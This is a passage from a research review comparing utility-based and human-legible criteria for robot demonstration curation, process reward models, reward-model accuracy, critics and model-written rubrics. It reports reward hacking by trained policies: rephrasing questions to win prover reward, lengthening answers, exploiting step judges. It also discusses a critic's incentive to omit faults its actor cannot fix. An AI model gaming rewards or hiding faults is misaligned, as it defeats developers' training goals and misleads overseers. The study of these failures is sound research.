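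#### TuckBox and Bookshelf

Human judgments and utility scores differed most in two other tests on a real robot. In TuckBox, the robot had to get a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two-thirds of the demonstrations, the robot slid the bin into place, and in the rest it picked the bin up and moved it first. Agia and colleagues then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but couldn't be seen from outside. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After selection with CUPID, the policy picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

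DemInf and the combined score both failed here. Picking up the bin involves more varied movements than sliding it, and both methods treated the variation as a sign of low quality. They removed demonstrations of both kinds fairly evenly, so the new policies still slid the bin.

In Bookshelf, the robot had to pull out a book, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of each movement, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. The policy learned to rely on the background, so in tests with a white one it often pulled horizontally even when a second book was on top, which made that book fall. CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of white backgrounds, and removing those demonstrations raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. DemInf and the combined score favoured the more uniform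 horizontal pulls and barely helped.

Each of these rates comes from 25 attempts, so successes on Bookshelf rose from 11 to 21. That increase is unlikely to be luck, but the exact rates are uncertain.

Every demonstration in these tests completed its task. Someone who watched them one at a time could have approved them all and been right about each one, because the problem was in the mixture. Any legible criterion that judges items separately has this limit. People can still understand the problem, since "show both movements equally often with each background" is a clear rule for collecting data. CUPID also used attempts with the altered bin, which a rater watching only the demonstrations would not have seen. A person who knew about the bin's weight might well have preferred the demonstrations that picked it up.

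There is some evidence that CUPID finds faults that matter to more than one policy. Its scores came from small single-task policies, but its selections for the knot and the bin also improved a much larger general-purpose robot model.

### When utility scores agree with people

Other utility methods often choose the demonstrations that people would. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) defines a demonstration's quality as how much it helps lower the loss on a few examples of the desired behaviour. The paper's method, QoQ, filtered out failed demonstrations. Its success rates were up to 23 percentage points higher than those of similarity-based methods in simulation, and up to 30 points higher on real robots. Anyone could have recognised the failures by watching, so here the utility score mainly saved people that work.

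In *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation*, Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate how useful demonstrations are without further training. They run an existing policy on each demonstration and note how the demonstrated action differs from the one the policy predicts. Their method, PICKER, selects demonstrations where this difference points in the same direction as it does in similar situations on the target task. On three RoboMimic tasks, 76% of its selections came from operators labelled "better" and 10% from those labelled "worse", compared with 30% and 38% for random selection, although PICKER never used the labels. The success rate rose from 41% to 58%.

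PICKER's choices for one household task are also easy to explain. The robot had to put a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy. A method that matches images by appearance chose 23 demonstrations from the same scene, but in those the book went in the front compartment. PICKER chose only four of those, along with 22 from another scene in which the book went in the back compartment. Someone who read the task description would have made much the same choice.

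A utility score that departs from human judgment may still be wrong. When Jeong and colleagues tested QoQ on a harder problem, choosing useful demonstrations from other tasks, it did slightly worse than random selection in three of five settings, though most of these differences were too small to mean much. The methods in their comparison that train on the candidates were also unstable. Repeating the selection with a different random seed produced sets that overlapped by only 40% to 55%.

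### Cheap scores that miss obvious mistakes

Robot developers rarely watch every demonstration, and many rely on simple statistics such as the smoothness of a movement. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) tested seven such scores in a simple simulation of a robot arm picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. Bedi deliberately spoiled 40% of the demonstrations. In one version of the test, most of the defects were mild, such as shaky movements or a recording that stopped early. In the other, the gripper opened too soon and dropped the object.

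A general outlier-detection method that used only statistics about the robot's actions was excellent at finding the mild defects, with a ROC-AUC of 97%. ROC-AUC here is the chance that a method ranks a sound demonstration above a spoiled one. For the dropped objects, the method's ROC-AUC was 54%, hardly better than guessing. The smoothness score did worse than guessing on these, with a ROC-AUC of 24%, so it ranked the demonstration with the dropped object above the sound one about three times out of four.

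| Training set, with dropped objects | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Sound demonstrations only | 62.7 |
| Chosen by similarity to other demonstrations' actions and paths | 48.0 |
| Chosen by agreement with the dataset's typical path | 37.3 |
| No selection | 36.0 |
| Chosen by smoothness | 27.3 |

Both scores that account for the robot's path were fairly good at finding the dropped objects, with ROC-AUCs of 86% and 76%, but only one clearly improved the policy. A score can therefore detect bad demonstrations and still choose training data poorly, perhaps because it also discards good ones. Bedi concludes that developers should judge a selection method by the policy it produces.

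The audit is small, with one task and three training runs per result, and the drop below 36% for smoothness could be chance. Bedi also chose the defects partly to expose scores that ignore the robot's path. But the best result in the table came from removing exactly the demonstrations in which the robot drops the object. That criterion is legible, since a person could apply it by watching the recording. The scores that failed were easily computed substitutes for watching, so their failure is a reason to distrust automatic "quality" statistics, not people's standards.

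## Is a good reasoning step a correct one, or one that leads to the answer?

A line in a mathematical solution is easier to judge than a web page or a robot demonstration, because it usually either follows from the previous lines or doesn't. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, could therefore apply a legible criterion with little room for dispute. Many of these models instead learn from a utility criterion, which counts a step as good if a model that continues from it tends to reach the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) points out that researchers use the same name for both kinds of model.

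### Two kinds of label

Two datasets from 2023 set the pattern for later work, though both are now mainly of historical interest. For one of them, OpenAI paid people to mark about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions to competition problems from the MATH collection, and released the marks as PRM800K. A reward model trained on these marks picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained only on whether final answers were right. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also favors training on marked steps for safety, because it directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse.

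Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without the human marks. They define the quality of a step as its "potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure it, they have a model continue from the step N times, and a program checks the final answers. This gives two possible labels:

soft label = number of right answers / N

hard label = 1 if at least one answer is right, otherwise 0

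The soft label is the basic rollout label, the fraction of continuations from a step that reach the right answer. Suppose a solution contains the line "7 × 8 = 54", and six of eight continuations correct the error and reach the right answer. The false line scores 6/8, or 0.75. Another solution makes a correct substitution that leaves a difficult integral, and only one of eight continuations solves it and reaches the right answer. This correct step scores 1/8, or 0.125. A person would mark the first step wrong and the second right, while the hard label gives both a 1.

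The rollout labels are accurate by their own standard, since this model is more likely to succeed when it continues from the false line. They are wrong only if someone reads them as judgments of correctness.

Hard labels also depend on the number of continuations. If a model recovers from a certain false step 10% of the time, the chance of at least one recovery is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. A correct step with a true success rate of 12.5% has no successes in eight continuations about a third of the time. Using more continuations therefore makes hard labels less likely to reject correct steps but more likely to accept false ones. This fits a check by Wang, Li and colleagues on 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Hard labels agreed with human ones 86% of the time with four continuations per step, and agreement fell with more.

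Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, use a score between the two labels:

score = (1/η) × ln(average of e^(η × result))

The result of a continuation is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if wrong. When η is close to 0, the formula gives the soft label, and as η grows it approaches the hard one. At η = 10, the value used for one of the datasets, the false line in the example scores 0.97 and the difficult correct step 0.79. Choosing solutions with this score improved accuracy by 1% on GSM8K and 2% to 3% on MATH, compared with earlier process reward models.

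### How well rollouts match human marks

Agreement is lower on competition problems than the 86% found on school problems. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human marks in PRM800K's test set. They used seven models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters to write the continuations. The labels matched the human marks on 61% to 67% of steps, and those from one of the smallest models matched as often as those from any other. Sampling more continuations didn't remove the mismatch either.

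They argue that this follows from the definition. A rollout label depends on which model continues from the step, while the step's correctness does not. A more capable model will fail less often after correct steps, but it will also recover from more incorrect ones. Replacing a weak model with a strong one can therefore mean that fewer correct steps are labeled bad but more incorrect steps are labeled good.

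A reward model trained on such labels picks up the same faults. One problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A solution correctly divides out 3 and 7, then treats the remaining 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The reward model gave this step 88.9 out of 100. On another problem, it gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10 (18 + 3 + 2).

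### Two tests with different winners

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from different sources and ran two tests. In best-of-8, a policy writes eight solutions to each problem, the reward model picks one, and only its final answer is graded. In ProcessBench, the reward model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, and is high only if both accuracies are high.

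| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The differences are small on best-of-8 and much larger on ProcessBench. On best-of-8, all four reward models did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which gave 66.2%. The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their labels, whereas the human marks in PRM800K belong to a different set of solutions.

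On the school problems in GSM8K, the model trained on Qwen's rollout labels was the best of the four, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 68.2 for the model trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set in ProcessBench, it found 12% of the errors and reported errors in 46% of the flawless solutions. The model trained on human labels found 30% of the errors and reported errors in 14% of the flawless solutions. The rollout-trained model's poor results on Omni-MATH may be because continuations often fail on hard problems even when the step they start from is correct.

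Best-of-8 can also lower a reward model's score for correctly marking down a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step, because the model may then pick a different solution with a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues manually checked solutions with correct answers and found that a substantial share contained faulty steps, especially on harder problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error only 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on PRM800K.

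The two kinds of score should be combined differently. If three steps each have an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole solution has a 73% chance of having no errors. But if each 90% is a rollout estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer, it already accounts for later steps, so multiplying the three counts the same risk repeatedly. The last score alone is a better estimate of success. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked best for models trained on rollout labels, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better for those trained on human or model-judged labels.

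### Using both labels

Their remedy was a consensus filter. They kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where its first error was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest matched one trained on all the judge's labels at finding errors. Their final models used a larger filtered set and reached F1 scores of 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. They also beat the most common answer in best-of-8, with 67.6% and 69.3%. (OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model with instructions to act as a judge, already scored 87.9 on ProcessBench.)

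Xie and colleagues used a language model to identify successful continuations that had reached the answer by correcting the step in question, and counted these as failures. In the multiplication example, all six recoveries would become failures and the false line would score 0. The difficult correct step would still score 0.125. To deal with errors of that kind, they trained a reward model on the filtered labels, replaced labels that differed greatly from the model's predictions with those predictions, and repeated the process.

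The filter raised the average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3, and the repeated training raised it to 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 74.7% and then to 75.9%, about the same as taking the most common answer. So the opposite rankings in the Qwen table don't show that a judge must give up one ability to gain the other. At least when the original labels are this noisy, making them more accurate about which steps are correct also makes the judge better at picking answers.

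### Scoring a step by its progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reject both definitions of a good step. They think step scores should help a policy discover right answers, and that correctness is the wrong standard because a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps along the way. A rollout label, which estimates how often continuing from a step leads to the right answer, is also a flawed measure of usefulness because it mixes the value of the step with the value of the position before it.

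Suppose the model in the multiplication example had a success rate of 0.875 before the false line and 0.75 after it. The line did harm despite its high score, changing the rate by −0.125. If the rate was 0 before the difficult substitution and 0.125 after it, that step helped, changing the rate by +0.125. Ranking the steps by these changes puts the substitution above the false line, as a person would expect.

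The general formula uses a separate model, the prover, written μ. Let V^μ(s) be the prover's chance of reaching the right answer from the partial solution s, and Q^μ(s, a) its chance after adding step a. The progress, or advantage, of the step is

A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

The policy π then trains on a combination of its own chance of success and the prover's progress:

reward for a step = Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a)

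where α sets the weight of progress.

Setlur and colleagues need a separate prover because standard reinforcement learning methods already compute the policy's own progress from the final results, so using it adds nothing. The choice of prover also matters. A prover that can solve the problem from any starting point has a success probability of 1 before and after every step, so its progress is always 1 − 1 = 0. For a prover that never succeeds, progress is always 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases good and bad steps get the same score, and the policy learns only from the outcome.

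A convenient way to make a prover of intermediate strength is to let the policy attempt each problem K times and keep a right answer if there is one. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and a checker recognises right answers perfectly, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^K

The table shows the progress it assigns to a step that doubles the policy's own chance from 10% to 20%.

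| K | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 4 | 34% | 59% | 25 points |
| 32 | 97% | 99.9% | 3 points |

In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. A prover can even be weaker than the policy. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover was more useful than the policy itself, presumably because the smaller model distinguished good steps from bad ones better.

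The subtraction is needed to prevent reward hacking. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps only by a strong prover's chance of success, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve a rephrased problem just as well as the original, so every rephrasing earned a high score. The subtraction removes that incentive because rephrasing makes no progress.

Process advantage verifiers are models trained to predict progress. One test on MATH used them to guide beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising at each step. This was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with a reward model trained on outcomes. The saving in computation is less clear, because the paper reports a factor of 1.5 to 5 in its abstract and 5 to 10 in its results section.

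The second test used reinforcement learning to train policies with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress to the reward improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth as many samples. Earlier automatic step scores had improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. With modest search, the trained policy also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

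### What later work made of progress scores

*Rewarding Progress* treats the choice of prover as critical. The later *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) seems at first to make that choice irrelevant, because it proves that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward model. Summing progress over a whole solution makes this plausible. Suppose a prover's chance of reaching the right answer goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.5 to 1. The steps score +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5, for a total of 0.6, which is the final result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the starting chance. The starting chance is the same for every solution to that problem, so every prover's totals rank right solutions above wrong ones.

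The prover affects only how credit is distributed over the steps. That can still determine how quickly a policy learns, so the theorem is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' experiments. The same paper proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. In practice, such a factor can mean needing much more data, so this is a weaker argument against step scores than it sounds.

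*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) includes a simpler version of the method, which estimates a best-of-4 prover's progress from rollouts instead of training a network to predict it. If the policy never solves a problem, its success rate q is 0, and by the best-of-K formula the success rate of best-of-4 is also 0. Progress is then 0 at every step, so it gives no useful signal unless the prover is a different model or the problem is easier.

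*StepWiser* (2025) labels each chunk of reasoning by comparing rollouts from before and after it, then trains a judge to reason in writing before giving its verdict. A person can read this reasoning, but training rewards the judge only when its verdict matches the label. The judge may therefore write about whether a chunk is correct, even though the label measures whether it helped reach the answer.

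### After the early datasets

The main successor to PRM800K and Math-Shepherd is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which uses no step labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how reasoning models have made much of their progress in mathematics and programming this way. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions and compares each result with the group's average. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) notes that every token in a solution then gets the same credit. GRPO therefore reinforces a false line in a solution with a right answer as much as the rest of the solution.

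The comparison also gives no signal when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails. This is a serious problem in long tasks where a model uses tools, and researchers have returned to step scores for these tasks. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) adds step scores to the outcome reward so that training can distinguish between attempts with identical results.

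Correctness is harder to define in these tasks. Opening a certain file may be neither right nor wrong, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers have to estimate the value of such actions from the eventual outcome. The paper instead proposes having a program check each step against the operation's declared inputs and outputs. Anyone can verify these checks, but the checks can't show that opening the file was a good idea. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) predicts that the two kinds of feedback will agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, so the mismatch in PRM800K may be mild compared with other fields.

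Where people can still state a standard for a good step, recent standards require more than correctness. *VersaPRM* (2025) calls a step good if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate to what came before and a reasonable direction to take. A logical step passes even if it leads the wrong way. *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers systems that search for documents, requires each step to be logically valid and supported by the retrieved passages, and its judge writes a rationale before judging the step. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes the PRMBench benchmark, whose error types include failures of simplicity. Rollouts will usually miss these, since a redundant line rarely prevents a model from reaching the answer.

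Policies can exploit a reward model even when it was trained on correctness labels. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that any learned step judge can have systematic faults that policies exploit, and Gadetsky and colleagues found that a model trained on PRM800K's human labels was prone to rapid reward hacking. Their alternative uses no step labels or known answers. They measure the probability a language model assigns to the marks "correct" and "incorrect" after each step, across several solutions at once, and train a reward model to choose the most plausible position for the first error. This reward model was up to 15 percentage points more accurate on ProcessBench than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. Policies trained with it still hacked the reward, but less often and less severely.

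### What a reviewer can conclude

For search and training, a developer wants to know which partial solutions are worth continuing, and scores based on success measure this directly. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) describes its step scorer as a substitute for compute-intensive sampling. Setlur and colleagues' results are the best evidence that such scores work, provided they measure progress. For finding errors, the Qwen comparison and the poor match with PRM800K both favour correctness labels by a wide margin. A developer who trains on success-based scores and then uses them to check correctness will miss false steps that models routinely repair.

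| Evidence about a step | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A person marks it correct | The step is valid, if the person is right | Whether it brings the answer closer |
| Rollout label of 0.75 | The sampled model often succeeds from here | Whether the step is true |
| Rollout label of 0.125 | The sampled model often fails from here | Whether the step is false |
| Progress of +0.2 | The step improved the prover's chances | Whether it is true, or would help another model |
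| The final answer is right | This attempt succeeded | Whether any given step is valid |

The numbers are also less precise than they look. With six successes in eight attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 35% to 97%. A reviewer who has the continuations can learn more by reading them to see whether the successful ones relied on the step or had to correct it.

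## Should reward models, critics and rubrics be judged by what they teach?

People usually test a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, with the better answer in each pair marked. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores that answer higher. This test is legible because anyone can read a pair and dispute the verdict. But developers mostly want a reward model for training policies, and a reward model that ranks answers well can still train a poor policy.

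### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes an answer more likely if the reward model scores it above the policy's average, and less likely if it scores below. If the answers the policy tends to write all get nearly the same score, the training signal is weak. The reward model's accuracy doesn't reflect this problem, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore also look at reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score.

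Suppose a policy writes a poor, a good and an excellent answer equally often, and two reward models score them.

| | Poor | Good | Excellent | Accuracy | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.00007 |
| Second reward model | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 67% | 0.20 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has one adjustable number that sets how likely it is. Training changes that number at a rate of

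push = probability of the answer × (its score − average score)

The first model gives the excellent answer a push of 1/3 × 0.01, about 0.003. The second gives it 1/3 × (0.9 − 0.63), about 0.09, or 27 times as much, and pushes the poor answer down 63 times as hard. The policy therefore learns much faster from the less accurate model at first. However, that model pushes the good answer up more than the excellent one, so with enough training the policy will give the good answer every time. Training with the first model would slowly lead the policy to the excellent answer.

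Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this small example. Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, but rescaling isn't a complete solution, because scores can be well spread over answers in general and still bunch together on those a particular policy writes.

Their main theorem gives a minimum training time:

time to raise the average reward by a set amount ≥ C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

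C depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers and other features of the policy and the training. The bound holds whether "reward" means the model's own scores or the true reward, which is what people want. In the example, the second variance is about 3,000 times the first, so the minimum time is about 14 times as long with the first model. High variance makes fast learning possible but doesn't guarantee it. The proof also assumes that training steps are very small and their direction is calculated exactly, whereas real training estimates it from samples.

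Two further theorems cover the simple policies with one number per answer. A perfectly accurate reward model can teach such a policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one teaches it quickly if it singles out one very good answer that the policy sometimes writes. A reward model that teaches one policy quickly can also be arbitrarily slow with another, because the two policies tend to write different answers.

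### What predicted learning

Razin and colleagues tested this by using six reward models to train Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences, and its scores were treated as the true reward. Five of the six reward models learned from different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. For the sixth, the researchers compressed the true reward scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in true reward after one pass through the training questions.

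| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the dataset's answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. There were only six reward models, one of which was included to show that a model's accuracy need not match how well it teaches, and the best predictor included accuracy as well as variance. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised the scores it gave more than training with any other model did, for every policy. But that model was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. No single reward model was best for all the policies.

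For the first couple of passes, one of the imperfect reward models taught the policy better than the true reward did. According to the paper, this advantage doesn't last. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect model and may fall because of reward hacking. Accurate reward models are usually less vulnerable to this. The case for high variance is therefore strongest for short training runs, which are common.

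A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which answers are used to test it. The reward model that learned only from the dataset's answers ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. Reward models with this pattern trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer can partly fix this and keep the test legible by asking people to compare answers from the policy that is about to be trained.

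### Mistakes that help

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove that some mistakes do no harm and others speed up learning. For example, a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer being scored. The helpful mistakes involve mediocre answers that the policy writes often.

Suppose a policy gives a poor answer 45% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and an excellent one 5%, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.3. By the formula above, the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the excellent one gets 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035. Training on the true reward therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, and Shang and colleagues show that a policy can get stuck near such answers for an arbitrarily long time.

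If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.05. The push on the mediocre answer becomes −0.025, and the push on the excellent one rises to about 0.048. The reward model's accuracy falls from 100% to 67% because it no longer separates poor answers from mediocre ones, but it now teaches better. By the same reasoning, partial credit can slow a policy's learning if the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

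Shang and colleagues used this theory to design versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless mistakes. Across three families of language models, these measures usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was sometimes still weak.

Other results also suggest that a reward model's benchmark score is at best a rough guide to how well it will train a policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on three benchmarks of personal preferences with how they rank when used to train policies, and reports correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that better scores on RewardBench, a popular accuracy test, did not necessarily produce better policies. It suggests that vulnerability to reward hacking matters more once scores are above about 90. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter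 reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

Accuracy is a better test when the reward model only has to choose among finished answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate model is always optimal for this, since picking the top answer requires only ranking the answers correctly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that its accuracy scores strongly predict how well reward models do this task. For training, it finds that results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family.

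A developer choosing a reward model for training should try it on the intended policy, since no benchmark ranking can replace that test. But a short trial can favor a reward model whose flaws the policy has not yet learned to exploit, so the developer still needs comparisons with human judgments to detect those flaws.

### Critics that find the error but don't help fix it

A critic is a model that writes feedback on another model's output, so it could teach more than a single score can. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) judged critiques by how helpful people found them. More recent work often tests whether a model can use the critique to improve its answer.

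Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, found that a critic can judge solutions well but barely help a model improve them. They trained a critic to imitate good critiques of mathematical solutions and tested it on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition. It correctly judged whether a solution was right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before training. But when the model that wrote the solutions revised them with the critic's help, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. For a stronger model, the trained critic was more accurate than the untrained one but led to slightly worse revisions.

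Many critiques located the error and then offered vague advice or repeated the problem's requirements. Some reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. Tang and colleagues therefore trained the critic further with reinforcement learning and this reward:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ × (share of revisions that are right)

The second part of the reward counts only if the solution was wrong and the critic rejected it. Suppose λ is 1, the critic correctly rejects a solution, and three of eight revisions then reach the right answer. The reward is 1 + 3/8, or 1.375. If the critic had approved that solution, the reward would be 0.

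After this training, accuracy with revision was 21.2%. Only part of the gain came from the revision reward. The researchers first trained the critic on verdicts alone, which raised accuracy to 18.5%. From there, more training of the same kind brought it to 19.6%, while switching to the full reward brought it to 21.2%. The revision reward itself therefore added 1.6 points, and it added 1.3 and 2.1 points on two other sets of problems. Much of the original weakness thus came from teaching the critic by imitation, and training it on verdicts fixed a good part of that weakness.

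The final critics also found the first wrong step in a solution about as well as or better than earlier specialised critics, although they had no step labels. In this case, at least, making critics useful to the policy did not make them worse at finding errors.

Judging a critique only by the revised answer can credit it for improvements the model would have made anyway. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) points out that this test can keep vague or irrelevant critiques. Its method keeps a critique only if the revised answer is right and a separate check finds the feedback relevant and useful. A critic could also earn a high revision reward by simply supplying the answer, without teaching much. When choosing examples for imitation, Tang and colleagues removed critiques that might leak solutions.

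### A critic for one particular actor

Unlike mathematical answers, stories and research reports are not easy to check. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) train a critic of such texts for one actor, the model that writes and revises them.

They first tested whether better-looking feedback is more useful. A language-model judge rated critiques from a 32-billion-parameter critic slightly higher than those from an 8-billion-parameter critic. But an 8-billion-parameter actor followed the larger critic's feedback less closely, and its revisions improved by only 0.09 points more on a ten-point scale. Giving the same critiques to a larger actor helped much more, by 0.31 points.

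In one case, two critics gave feedback on a story about martial arts and calligraphy. The smaller critic asked for a rival and a stronger role for the mentor, and the actor mostly made those changes. The larger critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the actor adopted only scattered pieces of it. The actor scored 3.50 for following that critique, compared with 8.75 for the simpler one.

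The training method works as follows:

1. The actor writes a response.
2. The critic writes four critiques of it, and the actor makes a separate revision for each.
3. A judge reads the instruction, the response, the critique and the revision together. It considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the actor followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the instruction.
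4. The judge gives each critique a score from 1 to 10, and training makes the critiques that scored above the group's average more likely.
5. The actor then trains to prefer its improved revisions to its first attempts. The critic adapts to the new actor, and the cycle repeats.

To check that the critiques themselves were helping, Kim and colleagues had the same actor revise the same texts with different kinds of feedback. The table shows the improvement on WritingBench, where the original texts scored 72.33.

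| Feedback | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| A critique of some other text | +0.55 |
| Critic trained to write good-looking critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic trained only on whether the revision was better | +2.11 |
| Critic trained with the full method | +2.78 |

The actor improved its text by almost a point with no feedback, so better revisions are weak evidence of a good critique. The full method did best because it also checks whether the actor made the suggested change. A language model gave these scores, but people also preferred the final system's writing in blind comparisons.

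Matching the critic to the actor also helped. The actor improved by 3.63 points after training on revisions guided by its own critic, and by 2.75 and 2.29 points when the critics had been trained for two smaller actors. Most of what a critic learns therefore carries over to another actor, at least among these fairly similar models.

#### What happens to feedback for people

These critiques are still in plain language, and the judge checks that they describe real weaknesses. But the critic has an incentive to leave out faults that its actor can't fix. An editor who read its comments on the martial-arts story might never learn that the climax needed rebuilding. A skilled human writer might have benefited more from the larger critic's redesign.

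Kim and colleagues asked people to compare the finished texts, but not whether the critiques were useful to a human reader. A developer who wants people to use the feedback would have to test its usefulness to them separately, as the 2022 study did. Such a critic may raise no complaint because the text is fine, or because the actor could not have used the complaint.

### Rubrics that ask for the wrong things

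A rubric seems to avoid this conflict, because a person and a program can apply the same written checks. Developers increasingly have language models write these checks, since experts need a lot of time to write a separate rubric for every question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers. Experts wrote a rubric of yes-or-no checks for each question without seeing the answers.

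For 100 of the pairs, people and Google's Gemini tried to pick the better answer using either the experts' rubric or one Gemini had written.

| Evaluator | Accuracy with human-written rubric (%) | Accuracy with model-written rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 |

People scored 31 points lower with the model-written rubrics than with the experts' rubrics, while replacing people with Gemini lowered scores by only 7 to 9 points. The model-written checks were readable, but they often tested the wrong things. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%.

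In another case, a user wanted code to convert every SQL query for a different kind of database. The experts wanted an answer stating that this was unrealistic and handling a clearly defined subset of queries. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and rejected the honest answer as incomplete.

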